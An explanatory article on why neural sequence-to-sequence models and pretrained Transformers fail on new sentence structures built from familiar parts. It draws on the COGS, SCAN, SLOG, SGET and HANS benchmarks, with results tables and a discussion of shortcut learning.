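# Why neural models can fail on new sentence structures built from familiar parts

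## What it means for a sentence structure to be new when its parts are familiar

Compositional generalisation is the ability to work out what a new combination of words means from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. People rely on it constantly because most sentences they hear or read are new to them. Neural networks that process language have shown this ability only in part. Since 2018, researchers have measured it by training networks on small, controlled samples of language that deliberately leave something out, then testing them on what was missing. The networks of that period could often handle a known word in an unfamiliar role, but they mostly failed on new sentence structures, even those built from phrases they had seen many times.

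Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think networks learn shortcuts, meaning rules about surface word order that happen to fit the training sentences. Others blame the lack of a built-in preference for grammatical structure, flaws in the tests, or limits on what the networks can compute. Most of the controlled evidence comes from fairly small models from 2018 to 2023, so its figures describe those models, not the large systems of 2026.

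### The cake and the hedgehog

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, published a set of computer-generated English sentences for tests of this sort. One training sentence is "Noah ate the cake on the plate". One test sentence is "The cake on the table burned". Linguists divide such sentences into constituents, groups of words that each act as one unit, and they can write the division with brackets:

```
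Training
[S [NP Noah]
   [VP [V ate]
       [NP [NP the cake]
           [PP [P on] [NP the plate]]]]]

Test
[S [NP [NP the cake]
       [PP [P on] [NP the table]]]
   [VP [V burned]]]
```

Each pair of brackets encloses one constituent. S marks the whole sentence, NP a noun phrase, V a verb, VP a verb phrase, P a preposition and PP a prepositional phrase. "On the plate" is a modifier, a phrase that adds information to a noun. It combines with the noun phrase "the cake" to form a larger noun phrase.

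Every part of the test tree appears in training. The phrase "the cake on the table" appears as an object in "Emma ate the cake on the table", a training example given in *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023). Subjects followed by a lone verb also appear, as in "The drink froze". But Kim and Linzen put modifiers only on objects in training and only on subjects at test time, so no training sentence has a modifier inside its subject. This arrangement is best called the subject-modifier test.

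A learner's training sentences can be consistent with more than one grammar rule. The rule NP → NP PP lets any noun phrase consist of a smaller noun phrase plus a prepositional phrase, while the narrower rule NP(object) → NP PP allows this only for objects. Both fit every training sentence, but only the first covers "The cake on the table burned", where the modified noun phrase is the subject. Whether the learner can handle that sentence therefore depends on which rule it is biased toward before it sees any data.

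In other cases, only a word's position is new. For example, "hedgehog" appears once in the training set, as the subject of "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

```
Training   [S [NP a hedgehog] [VP [V ate]   [NP the cake]]]
Test       [S [NP the baby]   [VP [V liked] [NP the hedgehog]]]
```

The two trees have the same shape, and a learner has seen that shape with many other nouns in the object slot. This is lexical generalisation, where a known word fills a position in a known structure in which it had not appeared before. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, compare it to filling in a template. The cake pair requires structural generalisation, because the learner has no template with the right shape.

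Of the 21 kinds of test sentence in COGS, 18 are lexical and three are structural. The structural ones are the subject-modifier test and two tests of recursion depth, which is the number of times a type of phrase is nested inside another of the same type. For example, "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table" nests one prepositional phrase in another. Training sentences go up to depth two, and test sentences range from three to twelve. Deeper sentences are also longer, and networks have a separate, well-known weakness with long outputs. As Yao and Koller point out, the subject-modifier test changes the structure without adding length, which makes it a cleaner test of structure than the recursion tests.

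### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

The expectation that a competent learner should pass such tests goes back to a philosophical argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) used a few properties of human language and thought to argue against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple interconnected units.

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Fodor and Pylyshyn stress that a word must therefore contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. "Cake" means the same whether somebody eats the cake or the cake burns. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

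Systematicity is a connection between abilities. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Somebody who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could easily know how to say one but not the other, because one can learn any page without learning the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference in terms of constituents. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a sentence may consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, then anyone who knows the rule can form both sentences.

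Productivity concerns how many sentences a speaker can handle. The number is unlimited in principle because phrases can nest inside phrases indefinitely, but this claim sets aside limits on memory and patience, and a critic may not accept that idealisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, which does not depend on an unlimited capacity. The subject-modifier test probes systematicity, while the depth tests are closer to tests of productivity.

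Their objection to networks was that nothing in a network's design guarantees either property. The internal state that stands for "John loves the girl" need not contain separate parts for John, loving and the girl, so a network could process that sentence correctly and fail on "the girl loves John". They did allow that a network might implement a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the scope of the argument with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could behave perfectly by storing the four as a list, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four and never just three. On this reading, the 1988 challenge is to explain systematic behaviour, which a high test score does not do. A low score on a fair test is more informative,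 because it shows that the behaviour is missing.

It is less obvious what a person would do with the COGS training set. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never pass through a stage in which subject and object noun phrases have different internal structures, which favours the general rule NP → NP PP. But children get more help than the networks, which see no modified subjects in training. In a sample of speech to children, Kim and Linzen counted over 100 modifiers on objects and 13 on the subjects of declarative sentences, along with many standalone fragments such as "a disk from a game". They acknowledge that whether people would extend modifiers to subjects without any examples was untested.

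In 1994, Robert Hadley proposed a finer scale for such tests. A learner with weak systematicity can handle new combinations as long as each word stays in positions it held in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses, and strong systematicity covers words in positions they never held. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) places all the COGS tests at the strong level, including both the hedgehog and the cake examples. Hadley's scale therefore does not distinguish a word in a new position from a sentence with a new structure, a difference that turned out to matter a great deal.

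### SCAN and the return of the question

Tests of networks in the decades after 1988 gave mixed results. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) reopened the question for the kind of network then used for machine translation.

These were sequence-to-sequence models, networks that read one string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and write another, with no grammar built in. An encoder turns the input into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to produce the output one token at a time. Lake and Baroni's best overall model was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads words one by one and carries a memory forward, using learned gates to control what it keeps. The Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, instead uses attention, which lets each position in a sentence use information directly from the others.

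In Lake and Baroni's test, SCAN, a network translates commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the unseen ones right. The best score was only 20.8% when they trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on those that need 24 to 48.

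The third experiment came closest to the 1988 argument. The training set contained "jump" only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of command. The best network scored 1.2% on commands such as "jump twice", but when "turn left" was held back in the same way, the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the action LTURN also appearing in the outputs of other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only in the output of "jump". Adding 8 different composed "jump" commands to the training set raised the score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner with the rule "do x twice means x x" should not need 32 examples, so the networks were learning something more gradual.

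SCAN is no longer a useful measure of current systems. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the field, reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 16.7% on one of SCAN's compositional splits with a standard prompt and 99.7% with newer prompting methods. One of these methods, introduced in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), breaks "look opposite right thrice" into steps, first "look opposite right" and then the whole command. It needs only 14 worked examples, according to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022). But the examples in the prompt demonstrate how to take a command apart, which Lake and Baroni wanted networks to discover for themselves.

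In 2023 Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a Transformer trained on many small artificial languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that network on 100 random strings from a grammar Lake and Baroni had used. It interpreted 51 of the strings correctly under every pairing of words with meanings, and 25 under none.

SCAN cannot test the cake example because its 13 words include no nouns, its commands are all imperatives with no subjects to modify, and its grammar has no recursion. Its "jump" experiment is closer to the hedgehog example than to the cake example, since "walk twice" already supplies the structure for "jump twice". Kim and Linzen built COGS because progress on such a small fragment might not carry over to natural language.

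### Reading a logical form

COGS is a test of semantic parsing, the task of converting a sentence into a logical form, a symbolic statement of what the sentence means. The point of asking for one is that it commits the model to an answer about who did what to whom. Wu and colleagues print the correct output for the test sentence, a single line made up of four statements. Each thing or event in it has a label such as `x_1`, where the number is the position of its word, counted from zero:

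```
The   cake   on   the   table   burned
 0     1     2     3      4       5
```

From left to right, the line consists of these pieces:

| Piece | Reading |
|---|---|
| `*cake(x_1) ;` | x_1 is a cake; the asterisk stands for "the" and would be absent for "a cake", and the semicolon separates a "the" phrase from what follows |
| `*table(x_4) ;` | x_4 is a table, again with "the" |
| `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)` | the cake x_1 is on the table x_4 ("nmod" is short for nominal modifier) |
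| `AND` | both statements hold |
| `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)` | x_5 is an event of burning, and its theme, the thing that undergoes it, is x_1 |

The last piece depends on the sentence's structure. The noun nearest to "burned" is "table", but x_1 is the cake. To get this right, a model has to treat "the cake on the table" as one unit headed by "cake".

The training sentence has this form:

```
*cake(x_3) ; *plate(x_6) ; eat.agent(x_1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)
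```

Noah is the agent, the one who acts, and a proper name appears as itself, without a variable number. An English speaker could also take the sentence to mean that the eating happened on the plate. COGS excludes that reading and always attaches the phrase to the noun. The statements follow the order of their variable numbers, so the modifier comes last in this output and before the verb in the other. Wu and colleagues object that this numbering makes COGS a test of more than meaning.

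Kim and Linzen trained LSTMs and Transformers of about ten million parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 24,155 examples. Yao and Koller instead started with BART and T5, two Transformers already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and fine-tuned them, which means continuing their training on examples of the new task. They compared the results with those of structure-aware parsers, which first build an explicit tree or typed combination of the words and then derive the meaning from it.

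The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if all of it is correct. An output gets no credit even if its only error is writing `x_4` for `x_1` in the last piece, which would mean that the table burned, or leaving out a bracket. By this measure, Kim and Linzen's networks were right on 96% to 99% of new sentences of the familiar kinds, and on practically none with a modified subject.

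## How far accuracy falls when only the sentence structure is new

COGS has 1,000 test sentences of each of its 21 kinds. Over all 21,000, Kim and Linzen's Transformer scored 35%, an LSTM that reads from left to right scored 32%, and an LSTM that reads in both directions scored 16%. The same networks were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of sentence, so accuracy fell by more than 60 points. Later work recovered much of that loss, and almost all of what remained was in the three structural tests.

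The first results did not make this obvious, because scores on the lexical tests varied widely. The Transformer was right on 99% of passive sentences whose verb it had seen only in the active, and on 87% of sentences in which a noun it had seen only as an object became the subject. When a noun it had seen only as a subject became the object, as in the hedgehog example, it was right on 31%. It got nothing right when the test sentences used a verb that had appeared in training only as an isolated word. So a score of zero did not by itself point to a problem with structure.

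Kim and Linzen then raised the number of training examples for each such word from one to 100. The Transformer's score on the isolated verb rose from 0% to 89%, and its overall average rose from 35% to 63%. The extra examples were about particular words, so they gave no direct help with new structures, and every network still scored between 0% and 2% on the structural tests. Making the Transformer about five times larger did not help either. Its average fell to 20%, but its runs varied so much that this average is unreliable.

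Psychologists have found that people can understand three to five levels of the kind of nesting COGS uses, but the best network scored 3% at those depths. Few readers could follow a phrase nested twelve levels deep, so tests at that depth may be unreasonable.

### Better training and the same zeros

Kim and Linzen had stopped training their original networks too soon. They used early stopping, a common practice of ending training once the error on held-out sentences stops falling. Their held-out sentences were of the familiar kinds, which the networks learned quickly. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's own code, and the Transformer's score rose from 35% to 65%.

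Csordás and colleagues brought accuracy on the new structures to 81% with three more changes. They rescaled the numbers that encode words and positions so that neither overwhelms the other. They kept the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, constant. They also dropped label smoothing, which trains the network to put slightly less than full probability on the right answer. Accuracy on familiar sentences was 100% with both good and bad settings, so a researcher who looked only at those sentences could not have told which settings were better. The original set-up was also fragile, and changing only the random seed, from 1 to 2, lowered its score to 2.5%.

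The improved Transformer's 81%, up from 35%, came entirely from lexical generalisation. Yao and Koller scored the lexical and structural tests separately and found that the model was right on 95% of the lexical sentences and none of the structural ones. Because 18 of the 21 tests are lexical, a system that solves all of those and fails every structural sentence still scores 86%.

They found much the same in BART and T5, the two pretrained Transformers they had fine-tuned on COGS. For comparison they included two structure-aware parsers, LeAR and AM-Parser. The figures are percentages of exact matches:

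| System | Modifier on subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with improved training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 81 |
| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 | 79 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 | 83 |
| LeAR | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| AM-Parser | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

The first column matters most because sentence length cannot explain its results. "The cake on the table burned" has six words, one fewer than the training sentence "Noah ate the cake on the plate". Length may play a part in the depth tests, where BART's accuracy on nested prepositional phrases dropped quickly with each added level.

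Sequence-to-sequence models that other researchers had built with COGS in mind did no better on the subject-modifier test. The strongest of them in Yao and Koller's comparison, by Zheng and Lapata, reached 99% on the lexical tests, 39% on nested prepositional phrases and 12% on nested clauses, but 0% on modified subjects. A model by Qiu and colleagues was an apparent exception, scoring 100% on everything, but they had first used a grammar to generate additional training sentences, including deeper ones. One of its developers said the network could then handle the depths in the enlarged training set but no greater ones.

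### Trees and word classes in place of meanings

All these scores depend on COGS's logical forms, which use numbered variables and a fixed order of statements. The networks may have processed the sentences well enough but made errors in producing this notation. To test this, Yao and Koller kept the sentences and replaced the logical forms with different outputs.

In the first variant, Syntax-COGS, the model must write the sentence's tree as labelled brackets. BART scored 0% on modified subjects and T5 scored 5%, while both scored 99% on the lexical tests. On the two depth tests, they scored between 7% and 22%. The Neural Berkeley Parser, which searches for the best tree and can only output a tree, scored 84% on modified subjects and at least 95% on the other tests.

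The second variant, POS-COGS, is a very easy task in which the model only has to name each word's part of speech. The right output for "The cake on the table burned" is "Det N P Det N V" (determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb). BART and T5 both scored 98% on the lexical tests and 0% on modified subjects. Yao and Koller compared them with a lookup table that gives every word the tag it had most often in training. The table scored 92% on modified subjects, 98% on nested clauses and 100% on nested prepositional phrases.

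It is odd that a pretrained Transformer does worse than a lookup table, but the comparison is not quite even. The table always produces exactly one tag per word, whereas BART and T5 write a string of any length. In one example, T5 wrote eleven tags for a nine-word sentence. If the models still fail when the output has no variable numbers, those numbers cannot be the whole problem. In all three tasks, the model must write familiar symbols in an order that no training output had.

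### SLOG and its seventeen structures

Three structural tests are weak evidence for a general claim, and length complicates all but one of them. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) keeps those three and adds 14 more, again with 1,000 sentences each. Many of the new tests involve a gap, an empty position whose phrase appears elsewhere in the sentence. For instance, in "the dog that Max held", the dog is what Max held, even though nothing follows the verb.

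| What is new | Tests | Example from training | Example from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion depth | 6 | Depths 0 to 2, and 4 | Depth 3, and depths 5 to 12 |
| Position of a modifier | 4 | Noah saw the cat that froze. | The cat that froze smiled. |
| Position of a gap | 2 | What did Emma see? | Who did Noah give the cake to? |
| Type of question | 5 | What did the cat see? | What did Emma say that the cat found? |

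The training set grew to 32,755 examples and includes relative clauses on direct objects, simple questions with "who" and "what", and 200 standalone modified noun phrases, such as "the cat on the table". In COGS, a modifier never occurred near the start of a training example, so a network might link modifiers to late positions in the sentence. The standalone phrases are meant to address this objection.

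Li and colleagues also made the scoring more lenient. Before comparing an output with the correct answer, they sorted the statements in both alphabetically and renumbered the variables, so that logical forms with the same meaning would match. T5's overall score rose from 23.4% to 40.6%. On questions such as "Who was helped by Emma?" it rose from 20% to 100%, so all of T5's errors there had been in notation. On modified subjects its score rose from 0% to 0.8%.

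Under the lenient scoring, a Transformer trained from scratch with Csordás and colleagues' settings got 27.1% overall, T5 got 40.6%, LLaMA (a pretrained language model with seven billion parameters) got 40.1%, and AM-Parser got 70.8%. All four were above 99% on familiar structures. AM-Parser did much worse than on COGS, where it had reached 98%, and it failed completely on two of the new tests. In one of these, a question word belongs to a verb in an embedded clause, as in the last row of the table, and the trees AM-Parser builds cannot represent that link.

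Scores vary widely around the averages. Every system scored above 93% on questions like "Who wanted to sleep?", which have the word order of an ordinary statement, but no Transformer got any sentence right in the deepest nesting test. "Structural generalisation" therefore covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, so it helps to change one thing and hold as much else constant as possible.

### One noun phrase in four positions

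The clearest comparison of this kind comes from the tests with modifiers. In training, "a cat on the mat" could be a direct object or stand alone. At test time Li and colleagues placed it in four other positions:

| Test sentence | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to **a cat on the mat**. | 95.5 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 93.6 |
| Emma gave a fish to **a cat on the mat**. | 22.9 | 50.5 | 75.5 | 100.0 |
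| Emma gave **a cat on the mat** a fish. | 4.5 | 9.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 |
| **A cat on a mat** ate a fish. | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |

In the first three sentences, the cat is the indirect object (the recipient), and no training sentence had a modified indirect object. All four rows are therefore equally new under the definition of a new structure. Yet T5 scored 97.5% on the first and 0.8% on the last, even though the two sentences use almost the same words.

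Li and colleagues point to words that separate a verb from the nouns that depend on it. In the third sentence, "mat" separates "gave" from "fish", and in the last it separates "cat" from "ate". The models tended to attach the verb to the nearer noun, for example by treating "mat" as the subject of "ate". In the first two sentences, the modified phrase comes at the end, so it cannot separate the verb from its nouns.

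That explains the bottom half of the table better than the top half. T5 lost 47 points between the first sentence and the second, although nothing intervenes in either. The usual mistake on the second sentence was to attach "on the mat" to the fish, the noun right after the verb, where modifiers had appeared in training.

Accuracy fell similarly with relative clauses. When the phrase was "a cat that slept", T5 scored 74.2%, 38.9%, 0.2% and 0.2% in the same four positions. LLaMA did worst in the third position, as in "Emma gave a cat that slept a fish", where it scored 0.3%, compared with 29.4% when the phrase was the subject. That sentence is easy to misread, and a human reader too may briefly think the cat "slept a fish".

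These four rows are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models either have a general rule for noun phrases or lack one. A model with the rule should do equally well in all four positions, and a model without it should fail in all four, unless something simpler than the rule happens to give the right answer for the passive sentence.

### Depth without extra length

SLOG also separates depth from length, which COGS could not do. Its training set has phrases nested up to two levels deep and others nested four deep, but none nested three deep. A sentence at depth three is therefore shorter than many training sentences of its type, so length can't explain a model's failure on it. For the deeper sentences, Li and colleagues divided the results by whether the correct output was longer than 229 tokens, the length of the longest training output.

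The nesting took three forms. Nested prepositional phrases, as in "the cat on the mat on the floor", and nested clauses, as in "Ava said that Emma liked that Max believed that the cat slept", both add material at the end. Centre embedding puts one clause in the middle of another, so that the outer clause has words on both sides of the inner one, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held".

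| Test | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Depth 3* | | | | |
| Prepositional phrases | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Clauses | 55.2 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Centre embedding | 0.0 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100 |
| *Depths 5 to 12, output of a familiar length* | | | | |
| Prepositional phrases | 29.3 | 37.0 | 46.0 | 100 |
| Clauses | 3.0 | 17.7 | 40.2 | 100 |
| Centre embedding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
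| *Depths 5 to 12, longer output* | | | | |
| All three kinds | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

Length clearly matters, because no Transformer got any sentence right once the correct output was longer than any in training. Depth matters too, because accuracy was already poor on deeper sentences whose outputs were of a familiar length. This middle group does not isolate depth perfectly, since the outputs for sentences five or more levels deep will still tend to be near the long end of the familiar range.

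The results at depth three are better evidence. The Transformer trained from scratch had seen centre embedding at depths one, two and four, but it got nothing right at depth three. It scored 98.7% on the equivalent test with prepositional phrases, though, so whether an unseen depth causes failure depends on the construction.

Handling deeper nesting and handling a phrase in a new position seem to be separate abilities. AM-Parser was perfect at every depth but got only 57.6% of the modified subjects right. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, combined a pretrained encoder with a small network that learns from data how neighbouring words combine. This system scored 67.3% on SLOG as a whole. It got every sentence right in all six depth tests but failed on every sentence with a prepositional phrase in the subject.

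Later in 2026, Wei's *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* replaced the learned rules with a fixed grammar in which each word's type records whether it combines with what is to its left or to its right. This raised the score on modified subjects to 92.8% and the overall score to 75.9%. With a stronger pretrained encoder, the overall score was 90.7%, about 20 points above AM-Parser and more than double the scores of T5 and LLaMA. Subjects with relative clauses remained hard even with this encoder, at 52.0%. Both papers state that SLOG's training set has no relative clauses or "wh-" questions, but Li and colleagues, who made the dataset, say the training set includes both. The task is therefore somewhat less extreme than Wei's account implies, although the scores are unaffected.

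### The same test in translation

The results so far all come from one family of artificial sentences and, apart from Yao and Koller's two variants, one kind of output. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2024) extends the tests to translation from English into Japanese. Japanese puts the verb last and places the equivalent of "on the table" before the noun it modifies, so translating word by word does not work.

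Kumon and colleagues' dataset, SGET, has 43,800 training sentences and 76,000 test sentences, each with one correct translation. They took several precautions against objections raised to earlier tests. They used Csordás and colleagues' training settings. For each kind of test that depends on particular training examples, they supplied 100 such examples, whereas COGS supplied one. They moved some modified objects to the front of the sentence so that the training data would include modifiers there. They also joined short sentences to make some training examples longer than any in the test set.

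A Transformer trained from scratch scored 99.3% on familiar structures and 48.7% on the generalisation tests. Llama 2, the pretrained successor of LLaMA, scored 99.4% and 80.6%. Among the individual tests, those with modifiers in the subject resemble the cake example most closely:

| New structure | Transformer from scratch | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective in the subject: The tall girl found the driver. | 68.4 | 96.5 |
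| Prepositional phrase in the subject: The baby in the room cried. | 11.9 | 93.6 |
| Relative clause in the subject: The kid that found Emma ate an apple. | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| Prepositional phrase in the subject of a question: What did the boy in the car eat? | 0.1 | 23.4 |

The Transformer's 11.9% averages two kinds of sentence. The model scored 3.5% when the modified subject began the whole sentence and 20.2% when it began a clause inside another sentence, as in "Emma said that the baby in the room cried". The failure on modified subjects is therefore not limited to logical forms. Adjectives lowered accuracy far less. Kumon and colleagues attribute this to word order, since an adjective comes before its noun in both languages.

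Adjectives were an exception in the depth tests too. After training on sentences with one, two or four adjectives in a row, the Transformer correctly translated 99.5% of sentences with five or six. For prepositional phrases nested five or six deep, its accuracy was 10.5%, and only 2.4% without the long joined sentences in training. At depth three, adding those sentences raised accuracy from 49.4% to 71.5% for prepositional phrases and from 31.3% to 73.3% for centre embedding. Training on long sentences thus removes part of the difficulty even when the test sentences are not especially deep, but most of the failure at greater depths remains.

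The gap between the two kinds of generalisation was much narrower than in COGS. The Transformer averaged 58.2% on lexical tests that did not require a new word form, and 45.2% on structural ones. The structural average rose because it now included easy tests such as the rows of adjectives. The lexical average fell because some tests used words that the training set contained only in isolation, and the Transformer often replaced these with a different word beginning with the same characters.

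So the size of the gap depends a good deal on which tests and training sentences a dataset contains. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue that the gap comes entirely from the datasets. COGS has hundreds of nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase. When Moisio and colleagues added adjectives, plurals and other ordinary variety to the training sentences, Transformers did better on the subject-modifier test. Across their datasets, this kind of diversity was associated with better generalisation as strongly in lexical tests as in structural ones.

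Llama 2's 93.6% on modified subjects is harder to interpret. The model was pretrained on a vast amount of ordinary English, which has plenty of modified subjects, before Kumon and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the structure was new only relative to the fine-tuning data. But T5 and the first LLaMA were also pretrained, and they scored 0.8% and 28.9% on the comparable test in SLOG. The two studies differ in model size, output language and training sentences, any of which could explain the gap. Pretraining also helped unevenly, since Llama 2 reliably translated "The baby in the room cried" but failed on most questions with the same kind of subject.

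In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried another way to withhold combinations from a pretrained model. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to rewrite sentences, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive or a statement into a question. Some training examples applied two such changes in a row. They then tested the model on pairs of familiar changes that never appeared together in the fine-tuning data. Its outputs often shared most of their words with the right answer but were seldom exactly right, unless the model had the result of the first change to work from. This is weaker evidence than the translation results because the researchers had only about 500 examples of each pairing. When they adjusted all of the model's parameters, it failed even on changes it had practised, probably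 because there was too little data.

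## The view that models learn surface shortcuts in place of grammatical rules

Training corrects a network only on the sentences in its training set, so a rule about word order does as well as a rule of grammar if it gives the right outputs for those sentences. In the COGS training set, no modifier separates a subject from its verb, so a network can find a verb's subject by taking the nearest noun before it. This shortcut fails on "The cake on the table burned", where the nearest noun before the verb is "table" but the subject is "cake".

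A rule like this would account for much of what the tests found. It works with any noun, however rare, so it would not lower scores on most lexical tests. It also works on every new sentence of a familiar kind, so high scores on those sentences cannot show that a model is using it. Adding more training sentences would not help if none of them had modified subjects. Consistent with this, Kim and Linzen found that extra examples of individual words left the structural scores near zero.

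Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works well on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but not on data that differ systematically. The intended rule works on all three. In their example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes, so it did no better than guessing when the locations no longer matched the shapes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a network does generalise, but not in the way anyone intended.

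### What the wrong answers look like

If a network has learned a shortcut, its mistakes should follow a pattern. The Transformers' usual errors on SLOG fit two rules. One links a verb to the nearest noun, so "A cat on the mat froze" is read as saying that the mat froze. The other attaches a modifier to the noun right after the verb. Li and colleagues note that this second rule is compatible with the training data.

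Together, these two rules account for the puzzling scores for "a cat on the mat" in its four new positions. The table shows whether each rule gives the right answer, with the post-verb rule read loosely as "attach the phrase to the first noun after the verb".

| Test sentence | Post-verb rule for modifiers | Nearest-noun rule for verbs | T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | right | right | 97.5 |
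| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | wrong | right | 50.5 |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | right | wrong | 9.7 |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | does not apply | wrong | 0.8 |

T5 did well only where neither rule leads to an error. Li and colleagues also found that in sentences like the third, models more often attached the modifier correctly but misidentified who gave what to whom, as the table would suggest. However, a model that always followed the post-verb rule would get every sentence of the second type wrong, and T5 got half of them right, so the rule is at most a tendency.

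Other mistakes repeat pieces of output that were common in training. The correct output for "Who did Noah give the cake to?" marks the recipient as unknown with `recipient(x, ?)`, which appeared in no training output. In 94.6% of these questions, T5 instead wrote `theme(x, ?)`, which marks the thing given as unknown and which it had seen in questions about objects. The models made a similar mistake with relative clauses. For "Ella cooked the servant that Emma gave a tool to", their output had Emma giving the servant to the tool.

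In the training data, a theme was 20 times more likely to be a numbered variable than a question mark. LLaMA and the Transformer trained from scratch often wrote a variable when a question such as "What did Emma sell to Liam?" called for a question mark. T5 got 98.5% of such questions right with the same training data, so frequency alone does not determine the output. AM-Parser's accuracy on some questions ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed, because those questions required word meanings that were rare in training.

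Yao and Koller give an example of a different mistake, which T5 made after fine-tuning on COGS. The sentence was "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", and these are the parts of the logical form that matter:

```
Correct   baby.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)   tray.nmod.in(x_4, x_7)   scream.agent(x_8, x_1)
T5        scream.agent(x_2, x_1)   scream.theme(x_2, x_4)   tray.nmod.in(x_4, x_7)
```

T5's version amounts to "The baby screamed a tray in the house". It numbers the screaming event `x_2`, the position of the word "on". In training sentences, the word after a short subject like "the baby" was normally a verb, and T5 seems to have treated "on" as one. It also labelled "on" as a verb when the task was to write a tree and when it was to write a list of word classes. Yao and Koller suggest that T5 was reusing the pattern of training sentences with a modified object, even though "scream" does not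 take an object here.

A single shortcut doesn't easily explain this. The noun nearest to "screamed" is "house", but T5 correctly identified the baby as the one who screamed and made its mistake elsewhere. The SLOG training set also contains sentences that contradict the nearest-noun rule, such as "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased". The dog is nearest to "chased", but the horse did the chasing. Models that scored above 99% on familiar structures presumably handled most sentences like this, yet they still wrongly identified the mat as the thing that froze. If they were using shortcuts, they must have had several, each tied to a particular kind of sentence.

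### Three heuristics in a test of inference

Researchers inferred the shortcuts above from mistakes they had already seen. It is more convincing to name a shortcut first and then build a test that any model using it must fail. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Their test, HANS, targets three heuristics that models might learn from MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 392,702 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues also counted the MNLI examples that support or contradict each heuristic.

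| Heuristic | The premise implies... | A pair on which it fails | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete constituent in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

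Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. The subsequence example has the same structure as "The cake on the table burned", and a model that takes the nearest noun as the subject will get it wrong.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: one that ignored word order, an LSTM, one that received a syntactic tree with each sentence, and BERT, a pretrained Transformer that was then among the best available. All four did well on MNLI's test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the heuristics gave the right answer, but when the heuristics gave the wrong one, accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did best on lexical overlap, but it was never right on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

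Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers scored about the same on both halves of the test, 75% and 77%, so they were probably not using the heuristics.

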